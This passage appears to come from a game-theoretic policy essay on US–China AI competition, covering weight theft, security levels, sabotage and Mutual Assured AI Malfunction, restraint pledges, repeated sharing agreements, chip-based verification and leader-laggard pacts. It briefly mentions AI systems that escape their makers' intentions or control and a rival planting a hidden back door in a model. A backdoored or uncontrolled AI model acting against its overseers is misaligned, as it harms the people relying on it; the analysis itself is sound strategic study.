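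This fits the Chinese developers' habit of giving away their best models while they were clearly behind. It also fits Alibaba's recent retreat from that habit, if the company now sees itself as closer to the front. But the draft export limits could explain the retreat equally well, as could the hope of earning more from customers.

Mladenovic and colleagues leave out theft and the cost of development. Adding theft should make openness more attractive, because publishing a system does little to help a rival that already has a stolen copy. When λ is 0.05, having sole use of the system adds only 0.3 to a lone builder's payoff, so the builder should publish if outsiders' contributions are worth more than 0.3 and it has little to lose from other countries having the system. If theft were instant and free, those contributions would have to be worth 2, or half the development cost, for the builder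 to do as well as in a joint project.

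## Protection, sabotage and preventive attack

So far the model has treated the copying lag as fixed. In practice a builder partly controls it by vetting staff, isolating computers and limiting who can reach the weights. Suppose each state can spend money on such security to lengthen the lag for its own system. A state that expects to build alone has a good reason to do this, because raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lengthens the lag from 4.3 to 8.3 months and raises its payoff from 7.8 to 9.

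A state that adds security can end up worse off because its rival responds. When λ passes c/(2a), or 1/3 in the example, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both states then build and get 6 each, when they could have shared and got 8 each. Once both have built the system, neither has anything to steal, so the extra security protects nothing.

A little security helps, however, because very quick theft leads to free-riding:

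| λ | Lag if ρ = 1 | What the states do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 days | One builds, the other copies | 6.3 and 8.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 months | Both share | 8 each |
| 0.3 | 4.3 months | Both share, or both build | 8 each, or 6 each |
| 0.5 | 8.3 months | Both build | 6 each |

One state alone can undo the outcome in the third row. If only State 1 raises its λ to 0.5, building becomes its dominant strategy. State 2 can foresee this, so it builds too.

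A bigger difference in security can leave the states with no stable pair of choices, because one of them always wants to change. Suppose State 1's system has a λ of 0.5 and State 2's has a λ of 0.2. State 1 prefers to build if State 2 shares (9 against 8) and to copy if State 2 builds (6.7 against 6). State 2 prefers to share if State 1 shares (8 against 7.2) and to build if State 1 builds (6 against 2.5). In the mixed equilibrium State 1 expects about 7.2 and State 2 about 7.0, so the better-protected state has also made itself worse off than it would be in a joint project.

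### Security that the rival can't see

A state that looked ahead would stop adding security before doing so broke up the joint project, provided its rival could see what it was doing. Hidden security is more tempting because a state could negotiate over a joint project, secretly protect its own laboratory, and then build alone while its partner still expected to share. With a λ of 0.5, it would get 9 minus the cost of the protection, which is more than 8 if the protection costs less than 1.

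The lag that matters for an agreement is the longest one either state could secretly buy at a reasonable price, which may be much longer than the present lag. Outsiders find it hard to judge a state's security, and a would-be thief may learn how good it is only by trying to break in.

In general, securing model weights might encourage a race because it makes winning more valuable, but it also makes losing worse because the loser stays behind for longer. In the example, the second effect is larger.

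### Thieves other than the rival

This argument considers theft only by the rival state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. If too much security lowers each state's payoff from 8 to 6, it is still worth having when it reduces the expected harm from such actors by more than 2. For a catastrophe that would do 20 of harm, it would have to cut the probability by more than ten percentage points.

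A state may be able to keep criminal gangs from stealing its systems without also stopping a great power's best spies. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists similar advice, not to pursue the highest security level, for those who want rivals to be able to check each other's AI projects. But a gang could then steal the rival's stolen copy instead, and the original builder has no say in how well the rival guards it.

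How much such a theft matters depends on how soon the gang could have obtained the capability anyway. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. After someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more actors find it worth acquiring, and keeping it from the dangerous ones takes more work even if policy stays the same.

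Suppose a capability is worth 1 to a large criminal group and 0.1 to a small one, and that reproducing it costs 4 now, with the cost halving every year. Reproducing it becomes worthwhile for the large group after two years and for the small one after a little over five. A control that doubles the cost, such as a restriction on chip exports, delays each of them by one year. This agrees with Sytsma's conclusion that such controls provide a limited amount of time. The report recommends using that time to build defences around the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with the capability, since those may stay scarce for longer.

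Theft quickly undoes such controls. A thief who pays 0.5 for a system that would cost 4 to reproduce avoids waiting three years for the cost to fall that far. For a group that could never attack a great power's data centres, theft is a step towards attacking someone with the stolen system rather than a substitute for attacking the data centres.

States that share a system will presumably want rules about its use, but those rules wouldn't bind a thief. If a stolen copy turned up, each partner might also suspect the other of leaking it. A laboratory with staff from two rival countries could well be harder to guard than a national one. If leaks from the shared laboratory reduced the system's value to each state by more than 2, both would rather build alone.

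The timing of security also matters. Suppose China steals an American company's poorly protected system, which greatly speeds up AI research, and the American government then secures the laboratory. China is now a closer rival, and the United States has more to gain from racing because its next system will be hard to steal. Strong security from the start would have left the United States further ahead, with more room to negotiate or slow down. The earlier example doesn't capture this, because its states build only one system.

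### When each can damage the other's project

A state can also interfere with its rival's project instead of copying it. Both countries interfere in the equilibrium of Root's model, and the sharing game's numbers can illustrate how such a result arises.

Suppose both states are building alone. Each can pay s = 0.5 to damage the other's project, and the damage delays the rival's system by a fraction δ of its useful life. With δ at 0.3, a delay of 4.3 months, a state that sabotages an innocent rival gains δa, or 1.8, from being the only owner for a while. Its victim loses δ(V + b), or 4.2. If each sabotages the other, neither has the system during the delay, and each loses δV, or 3, as well as the 0.5 it spent:

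| | State 2 leaves State 1 alone | State 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 leaves State 2 alone | 6, 6 | 1.8, 7.3 |
| State 1 sabotages | 7.3, 1.8 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Sabotage is the dominant strategy, and the states are again in a prisoner's dilemma, each receiving a payoff of 2.5 instead of 6. A state gains from sabotaging a peaceful rival if δa is greater than s. It gains from sabotaging a rival that is also a saboteur if δb is greater than s, because setting the rival back spares it the harm of being the only state without the system. The fear of losing, which did not affect whether a state would leave a joint project, now also affects whether it sabotages its rival.

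Root also adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, then the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. This is a little surprising for repeated play, which is the usual explanation for how rivals learn to cooperate. In Root's last model, cooperation could return because of accumulating danger from misuse, from AI systems that don't do what their makers intended, or from the technology spreading to others. A seemingly tolerable yearly risk of 2% grows to about 18% over ten years.

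The two countries cooperate to support non-proliferation, which means keeping the technology from spreading. Theft by outsiders is one way it would spread, so in this last model two states that had been sabotaging each other might share an interest in security.

### Stealing a project or stopping it

A state can't get the full benefit of both theft and sabotage, because a project it has damaged will take longer to produce anything to steal. A state that plans to copy instead of building expects V − λ(V + b), leaving aside its spending. If it delays its rival's project by a fraction δ, it gets only 1 − δ of that amount. Delay therefore hurts the copier if the amount is positive, which it is when λ is below V/(V + b).

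In the example, the limit is a λ of 0.71, or a lag of 15 months. A state that can steal the system sooner than that should want its rival's project to go well. But if b were 100, because the state feared for its independence, the limit would be about five weeks, and the state would want to stop the project unless it could steal the system within that time.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, describes a dilemma in which an American race for superintelligence invites either theft or attack. The paper assumes, as supporters of racing do, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Such an advantage would have to include the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear power that saw this coming might prefer a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, to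 waiting until it could no longer defend itself.

As a rough illustration of the dilemma, suppose that b stays at 100 and the rival can't finish a system of its own in time. Copying is then worth 9.5 − 110λ to the rival. Suppose also that a strike would certainly stop the project, and that the rival expects American retaliation to lower its payoff by 20. With a three-month lag, the rival gets about −15 by copying and −20 by striking, so it steals. With a six-month lag, copying yields about −34, so it strikes. It switches from stealing to striking at a lag of about 3.7 months. A builder that used security to lengthen the lag from three months to six would gain about 1 if nothing else changed, but would lose the whole project if the rival compared these payoffs and struck.

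In this account, a rival can steal instead of attacking, so blocking theft is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman describe three cases in which a race might not provoke an attack. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but this contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, which they think is probably impossible at the scale required. Or the rival might believe that it can win. The last case is the most plausible, but it offers little reassurance to a country hoping for a large lead, because that country would have to leave its rival a real chance of coming first.

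This argument against racing relies on the racers' own assumptions, and it weakens if they are wrong. With b back at 4, the rival's worst outcome is a payoff of −4, so a strike that reduced its payoff by 20 would not be worthwhile. A government might also hesitate to start a war over a forecast, even one it believed.

Theft can also be a step towards attack. A hacker who can read the weights may be able to alter them or corrupt the next training run. Delaney points out that China could plant a hidden back door in an American system, or claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own AI for military work. A builder that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to copy or to destroy, so it may respond to a theft as if it were the start of an attack.

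### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none makes the attempt. According to Delaney, they defend MAIM both as a description of the current situation and as a goal for governments.

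The sharing game shows how the threat could work. In the version without theft, a state that leaves the joint project gets 12 and its partner gets −4. Suppose the abandoned partner can delay the other's system by six months (δ = 0.39) by giving up 0.5 of its own payoff. The lone builder's payoff then falls to 5.7, less than the 8 it would have got by staying. The partner's rises from −4 to about −2.9, so it would want to carry out the threat. Any delay longer than about 3.5 months makes leaving worse than staying. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the capacity for sabotage, which lowered both states' payoffs to 2.5 when they were racing, helps them to share here.

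The threat of sabotage deters the builder only if it expects the sabotage to happen and succeed. In the example, it must put the probability above about 64%. For the real-world case, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless and, if so, a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months. Together these give a probability of 42%, and at that level leaving the joint project would still yield about 9.4 in the example. An attack that also did other damage would deter at a lower probability. Delaney then estimates a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, which puts the chance of MAIM as a whole at about 25%.

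Critics mostly doubt the threat itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, says the threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could strike the other hard enough without nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure, because the computing power for AI is now concentrated in a few places that are fairly easy to damage. The United States could move training underground or spread it over many sites, but that would take time and money, and China might catch up meanwhile.

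A state that can sabotage its rival may still hold back for fear of retaliation. In the example, sabotaging the builder improves the abandoned partner's position by only about 1.1, so the partner would refrain if it expected to lose more than that from retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives some precedents for sabotage: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and the Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. These show that states do sabotage weapons projects they fear, but none of the targets had a nuclear arsenal to match the saboteur's, whereas China and the United States both have large ones.

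It is also unclear what should trigger the sabotage. A nuclear strike is a single event that nobody could overlook, whereas an AI project grows gradually, and a careful builder might never take a step large enough to provoke a response. Delaney collects some answers. Vague limits can still deter, as NATO deters Russian jets without announcing exactly which incursions would lead it to shoot one down. A state could also start with cyberattacks and escalate, showing where its limits lie as it does so. These answers seem right, though they leave the builder to guess how much further it can go, and a wrong guess could do serious harm.

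Size matters too, according to *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, a post on LessWrong which argues that a huge prize can break deterrence. The example bears this out. The delay needed to stop a state leaving the joint project satisfies

δ > (a − c/2)/(V + a).

When a is 6, the required δ is 0.25. When a is 60, it is 0.83, a delay of about 21 months. As a grows without limit, the required δ approaches 1, so only permanent sabotage would be enough. MAIM is meant to restrain states that think superintelligence would let them dominate the world, but a temporary setback deters these states least.

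The comparison with nuclear weapons is also loose because a state that secretly sabotages a training run may avoid retaliation. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, each nuclear power gets 0 if neither strikes. If its rival strikes, it gets −4 by striking as well and −5 by holding back. Peace is stable because whoever strikes can expect to be struck in return. Root's equilibrium suggests what happens when both sides think they can get away with sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's project and to be able to sabotage it, and that states could deliberately increase both this visibility and the ability to sabotage.

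The logic of MAIM points towards deliberately weak defences, which are an odd thing for a government to adopt. For those who like the idea, Delaney suggests putting data centres far from cities and military bases, so that a rival can damage them without killing many people. A rival that can keep stealing the weights, however, may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage, although Delaney notes that China's shortage of chips could leave it behind even with the same models.

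### Promising not to use a lead

A leader that doesn't want its project attacked might try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" other countries, meaning to threaten their survival. An announcement alone does little to reassure rivals, because a government that did plan to trample them would say the same thing.

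Game theorists call this a signalling game. Here one player knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and the other sees only its actions. A signal is informative if an aggressive player would lose too much by imitating it. One way to send such a signal is by "tying hands", which means arranging to suffer a penalty for breaking a promise. A public pledge does this to some extent, since a leader who breaks it loses credibility at home and abroad.

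Suppose a rival would lose 100 if trampled and 20 from launching a preventive attack. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. If an aggressive government would gain 50 by trampling, the rival learns nothing from a pledge that carries a penalty of 10 for breaking it, because the aggressive government would make the pledge, wait until it had the system, and then break it. Only a penalty above 50 would distinguish aggressive governments from others, and ordinary embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Foreign governments could punish the United States only if it still needed their cooperation.

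In what they call the power shift problem, penalties that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that governments change. Even if the rival were certain that today's American government was restrained, a 30% chance of an aggressive one by the time the system was ready would be enough to justify an attack.

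The rival is less likely to attack if it is unsure not only of American intentions but also of whether AI could give one country such dominance and whether the United States would be that country. If it gives each of these three conditions for being trampled a 50% chance, the chance of being trampled is only 12.5%, and it doesn't attack. Patell and Guest argue that under this kind of uncertainty, modest measures may be enough to keep a rival from going to war. They consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how an AI system behaves, and more speculative devices that would make trampling very hard or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it.

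Private companies can't give these assurances on the government's behalf, and rivals may not distinguish the companies from the government. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

A leading state can more easily promise restraint when its rivals can steal its systems. A rival that expects to catch up, by theft or otherwise, needs the promise to hold only until it does, and a government's promise is more credible for the next six months than for the next twenty years. Tighter security lengthens the period the promise has to cover, so a leader that protects its model weights better also has to do more to reassure its rivals.

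A rival could also make itself less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. The same preparations by the state that is behind would reduce b. If b fell from 100 to 15, that state would do better to go without the system permanently than to launch a strike that reduced its payoff by 20.

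## Keeping a sharing agreement over many generations

So far, the two states have made one choice about one AI system. But a government that wants this generation of system will probably want the next one too, and if it leaves a joint project now, its rival may refuse to share later ones. The prospect of losing all later joint projects can keep both states in an agreement that either would break if there were only one system to build.

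Suppose the states play the sharing game once per generation, with the same payoffs each time, and a payoff one generation away counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. (From here on, δ is this discount factor rather than the delay in the sabotage examples.) Both states share until either builds alone, and then both build alone in every later generation, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

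It is easiest to measure everything from V − c, which each state gets when both build alone. Sharing brings a state c/2 more than that in every generation, for a total of c/2 divided by 1 − δ. A breach brings λa more in one generation and nothing extra afterwards. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as breaking it when c/2 ≥ λa(1 − δ), or

δ ≥ 1 − c/(2λa).

With the example's values, the lowest δ that sustains sharing is:

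| λ | Lag if ρ = 1 | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4.9 months | 0 |
| 0.4 | 6.1 months | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 months | 0.33 |
| 0.63 | 1 year | 0.47 |
| 1 | Copying is impossible | 0.67 |

Faster copying makes an agreement easier to keep because a state gains less by breaking it. The punishment stays the same, since two states that both build get 6 each instead of 8, however good their spies are.

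δ depends on more than a government's patience. If generations are two years apart, the government discounts the future by 5% a year, and each generation has a 30% chance of being the last, δ is about 0.63. That is enough for an agreement when the lag is a year, but not quite enough when copying is impossible.

A grim trigger is also a strange punishment for two governments to carry out, because both would be better off forgiving the breach and returning to sharing, even though neither gains by ending the punishment alone. A state that expects forgiveness has less to fear, so a milder threat is easier to believe. When λ is 0.5, building alone for one generation before returning to sharing is enough punishment if δ is at least 0.5. When copying is impossible, the punishment must last at least three generations, and a three-generation punishment is enough only if δ is at least about 0.81.

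When theft is very quick, the threat to build isn't credible, because the wronged state would rather copy. It can instead threaten to wait in every later generation and leave the offender to pay for everything. At a λ of 0.05, a state that refuses to pay its half gets 8.8 in that generation instead of the 8 from sharing, then 6.3 in each later generation as the builder. Paying is better if δ is at least 0.32. Repetition can therefore also deter free-riding, provided that the offender then builds alone rather than trying to outwait its rival.

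The companies in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* face a similar trade-off. A company that goes behind the broker's back saves its half of one fee, but loses its part in all later deals if the broker finds out and excludes it. The paper argues that the threat of exclusion is stronger when there are few companies, because they will almost certainly need each other again. Two rival great powers are an extreme case, because neither has another partner of the same size.

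### A lead that ends the contest

The agreement depends on each state being able to punish a breach in a later generation. If both states knew that the fifth generation would be the last, neither could punish a breach in that generation, so both would build alone. Neither would then have anything to lose by breaching the agreement in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, so they would never share. Uncertainty about which generation will be last prevents this and only lowers δ.

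A breach that itself ends the contest is worse. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a breach has a probability z of disabling the rival's programme for good, after which the winner gets 12 in every later generation. Sharing is then stable only if

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 6zδ.

The lowest δ that sustains the agreement rises from 0.33 to 0.42 when z is 10%, and to 0.56 when z is 20%. When z is above one third, no δ is high enough, because a more patient state cares more about both the punishment and a permanent victory, and the victory outweighs the punishment. Repetition therefore helps least for people who expect one system to settle everything, who are also the people who most want an agreement.

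### Breaches that stay hidden

The condition above also assumes that the partner notices a breach within a generation. If the breach stays hidden for one more generation, the offender collects the lone builder's payoff twice, and the lowest δ that keeps the agreement going becomes the square root of its earlier value. It rises from 0.33 to about 0.58 when λ is 0.5, and from 0.67 to 0.82 when copying is impossible.

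Hiding a breach for that long would be difficult in this game, because the joint project collapses when one state leaves. A state could more plausibly cheat by continuing to fund the joint project as cover while secretly building a better system. In the example, this costs the full 4 on top of its half share, so even if nobody ever noticed, the state would gain only if λ were above 2/3, a lag of about 13 months. Secret progress is more of a problem for agreements about pace, where a state can cheat just by working faster than promised.

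*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, is about such agreements. It starts from a call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 people signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort on the tools needed for a slowdown. Such a slowdown differs from sharing a project because each developer would still build and pay for its own systems.

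The two players in the paper are firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. At every moment, each firm picks a development speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing together at speed g, exactly along the threshold, and "racing" means going at full speed.

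A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at a rate of e^(αA − βB), where α is larger than β. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow faster than if both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). Suppose the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. Pacing is then sustainable only if this risk is at least as large as the extra growth. When it is, and the firms can see each other's progress, a grim trigger works here too. Both firms pace until one deviates, and then both race forever.

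If progress stays hidden until deployment, a cheating firm builds a lead that never closes, because its rival can only match the cheater's top speed once it responds. After a delay of D, the lead is D(1 − g).

How long a delay an agreement can survive depends on the risk. One of the paper's numerical examples has α at 2, β at 1, g at one half and a discount rate of 3. With a constant risk, the paper's formulas then give these limits, where one unit of time is what a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability:

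| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing is never sustainable |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so a short delay makes restraint possible without making it certain.

A firm can therefore benefit from committing to reveal its progress before deployment, because a shorter delay can allow an agreement that both firms prefer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside each company to track its internal research. It would be harder for two governments to find an evaluator that both would let in.

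The permanent lead is the least realistic assumption if theft is possible. A rival that discovered the breach could steal the hidden system and erase much of the lead, so the offender would have risked disaster for a shorter advantage. An agreement could then presumably survive longer delays than the table shows.

### Checking an agreement with chips

An agreement between states could rely on the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. The paper asks when a state would covertly break such an agreement. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 and winning an open race be worth u. Both losing the race and a disaster are worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in disaster, and w is the chance that the first state to defect would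 win a race that didn't, the agreement is stable when

u(1 − d)w < 1.

In the paper's example, u is 1.5 and d is 10%, so a state gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If inspectors catch a breach almost at once, the defector's chance should be close to 50%, well below that threshold. But if u were 2, meaning that winning was worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold would fall to 56%, and a head start of a few months might be enough to exceed it.

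If disaster is likely enough, even certain victory isn't worth the risk. The paper puts the threshold for d, the probability of disaster, at 1/u, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/u. When u is 1.5, this correction lowers the threshold from 67% to 33%, which favours cooperation. The paper acknowledges another error, whose correction would make racing more attractive. It treats losing to a rival as no better than a disaster, although a state would presumably rather lose to human rivals than to an AI system that nobody controls.

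Chips that only report violations leave both sides with plenty of unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement fails, a fast and dangerous race can start the same day. Chips that enforce the rules prevent most violations, but a state that gets around the lock can act while its rival's chips are still locked, which raises w. An enforced agreement may therefore be harder to break but more rewarding for a state that succeeds. According to the paper, this could make states less willing to sign one.

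The states would also have to trust the chips. One suggestion is to put two control processors in each device, one from each side, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. If inspectors also took apart one in every thousand finished devices, a saboteur who slipped 1,000 doctored chips into the supply would have a 63% chance of getting caught at that stage. These checks would not reveal a data centre full of ordinary chips that a state had secretly stockpiled, so the states would still need to track chip production and rely on spies.

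### Spies as inspectors

The hardware paper predicts that national intelligence agencies will look for cheating and report it, much as they do with nuclear weapons. In the sharing game, spies who can steal a secret system can also reveal that it exists, because a state can't copy a system without learning that its partner has built one. Short copying lags therefore tend to come with quick detection, and both help preserve an agreement. Tight security against theft may lengthen the lag and slow detection, making an agreement harder to keep.

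The spies don't have to be very good. Suppose a state can hide its breach, and its partner has a probability p of discovering it in each generation. Until then the cheat collects the lone builder's payoff every time. With λ at 0.5, sharing is stable if

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

When δ is 0.8, a one in eight chance of discovery per generation is enough to sustain the agreement. The required chance rises to one in two if δ is 0.5, or if δ is 0.8 but copying is impossible.

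False alarms may be the bigger difficulty. If spies wrongly report a breach in 10% of generations and the states follow a grim trigger, the agreement has only a 59% chance of lasting five generations even if nobody cheats. This is another reason to prefer limited punishments and to let an accused state clear itself. The hardware paper suggests that a state caught cheating could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, though a rival that had found one secret data centre would wonder how many others there were.

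Without an agreement, knowing more about a rival can do harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that trade safety for speed. Each state starts with a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works without causing a disaster that harms both states. A parameter called decisiveness determines how reliably the better performer wins. When decisiveness is zero, both states are equally likely to win, and as it grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 1.

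In that extreme case, if each state can see the other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader 0.9 ahead takes no risks. A leader only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of one third, which gives a two in three chance of disaster. Information about the rival therefore makes a race safer when the states are unequal and more dangerous when they are close.

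Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over all possible gaps, open information is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, openness and secrecy are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, and secrecy is safer above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will work, and to rise as success gets closer. If so, spying would reduce risk for years and then start to increase it.

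The paper uses historical examples to illustrate how information about a rival's progress can slow or speed up a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles and was far ahead. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4, the United States had 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Better information would probably have slowed that race. Sputnik, by contrast, showed the American government that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up a satellite programme that had been a low priority. These cases fit the model, but four selected examples (the other two are South Africa's secret nuclear weapons and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty) aren't enough to test it.

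Emery-Xu and colleagues' model contains no agreements. They note that information would play a different role if it did, because states could make their own behaviour depend on what they saw. For two closely matched states near the end of a decisive race, good intelligence therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, but it makes the race more dangerous if there is no agreement or the agreement breaks down.

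An inspector may also steal technical secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A state that is honestly sharing its system has less to lose from a spying inspector, since its partner already has the system, but it will have other secrets in the same building.

### When one state is ahead

So far the two states have been identical. Suppose instead that the United States, the leader, guards its systems better than China, so that a system it built alone would have a λ of 0.8 and one China built alone would have a λ of 0.4. If they split the cost equally, the United States keeps the agreement only if its δ is at least 0.58, while China needs only 0.17, so the agreement depends mainly on the United States, which is more tempted to leave. If the United States pays a third of the cost and China two thirds, both need a δ of at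 least 0.44. A laggard can thus help to keep a leader in the agreement by paying more than half the cost.

A more radical deal would let only one state do the dangerous research. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft by Stafford and Trager (2022) named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a pact. Two states build up a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, one discovery at a time. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Nobody knows beforehand which discovery will produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that benefits the winner and hurts the loser in every later period.

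Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts researching, both stop cooperating permanently. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both also expect fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. The leader doesn't share the final discovery, because the game ends at the breakthrough and the laggard can no longer punish it.

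The leader could pay the laggard in cash instead of sharing discoveries, but this may not stop the laggard from racing. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If it pays in instalments, the gap widens while the laggard sits idle, until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before it happened. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may fail at the outset. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. Cash works in some versions of the model, including some where sharing doesn't. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off.

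The size of the gap also affects whether the two states can agree to share. A laggard close behind has a good chance of winning and would rather compete, while a leader far ahead has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. In one example from Stafford and Trager, winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth -4. The laggard refuses a deal when the gap is one discovery, and the leader refuses when it is three or more, so a deal is possible only when the gap is two. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

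It doesn't always apply. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up without a pact, so a large gap prevents a race. If they are worth a lot, the two states can't reach a pact at any gap. Surprisingly, the middle case also requires high stakes. When Stafford and Trager cut the cost of losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it no longer feared a race enough.

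The pact can also survive some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, though it can't openly use what it finds and an accident would expose the research. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree on one transfer every few periods instead of one per discovery. Both arrangements work for some parameter values and fail for others. Under the second, an honest leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing new to hand over when a transfer is due, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

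Stafford and Trager see the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a real version of the pact. Under the treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear energy. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without weapons, some of them within a decade of building one, objected to a permanent division between countries that had them and countries that didn't, so the superpowers added promises of civilian technology. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

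Scholars disagree about how much the bargain contributed. Some historians doubt that the United States meant to trade technology for restraint, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek weapons. The superpowers made the offer to many weaker countries, several of them allies under their protection. China would be giving up its own transformative AI in favour of its main rival, with no one to protect it from that rival afterwards, so the technology it received in return would have to be very valuable.

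### What theft does to the leader's position

Stafford and Trager leave out theft, but theft would weaken the leader's bargaining position. The leader shares its older discoveries in exchange for the laggard's restraint, and a laggard that could steal them would get them without holding back. The threat to stop sharing would then be much less effective. The pact would also have to count theft as a breach, because a laggard that did no research but stole each new discovery on the day the leader made it would be level with the leader when the breakthrough came.

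The sharing game roughly shows how much bargaining power the leader loses. Suppose the leader can make one final offer and will build alone if the laggard refuses. With a copying lag of 3.5 months or more, the laggard's best alternative is to build its own system and get 6, so it would pay up to 4, the whole cost of the joint project, for a share in it. With a lag of 2.7 months, it can get 6.7 by copying, so it would pay at most 3.3. At 1.3 months, it would pay at most 1.9.

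Theft can also make a deal possible where there was none. In the example where sharing works only at a gap of two discoveries, a leader that is three ahead refuses to share. If the laggard steals one discovery, the gap falls to two and the leader has a reason to bargain. If it steals a second, the gap falls to one and the laggard no longer wants the pact. Theft could make cash payments work for a similar reason. They fail because the laggard falls too far behind to be dangerous, which repeated theft would prevent.

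A leader in this position would do better to offer things that are hard to steal. These might include chips, training for the laggard's engineers, or the experience of running a system safely, which Stafford and Trager count as part of what a leader can share. For the United States, chips are the most valuable of these and the riskiest, because a state that has plenty of them can run a stolen system at full scale and resume the race whenever it likes.

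## Accidents that harm both states

The payoffs so far leave out the danger that an AI system causes a disaster. Suppose each separately run system has a probability p of causing one, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by D, whichever state ran the system. A joint project counts as one system, and a stolen copy counts as a second. If p is 5% and D is 40, each state's expected loss is 2 with one system. With two systems, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 9.75%, and each state's expected loss is 3.9.

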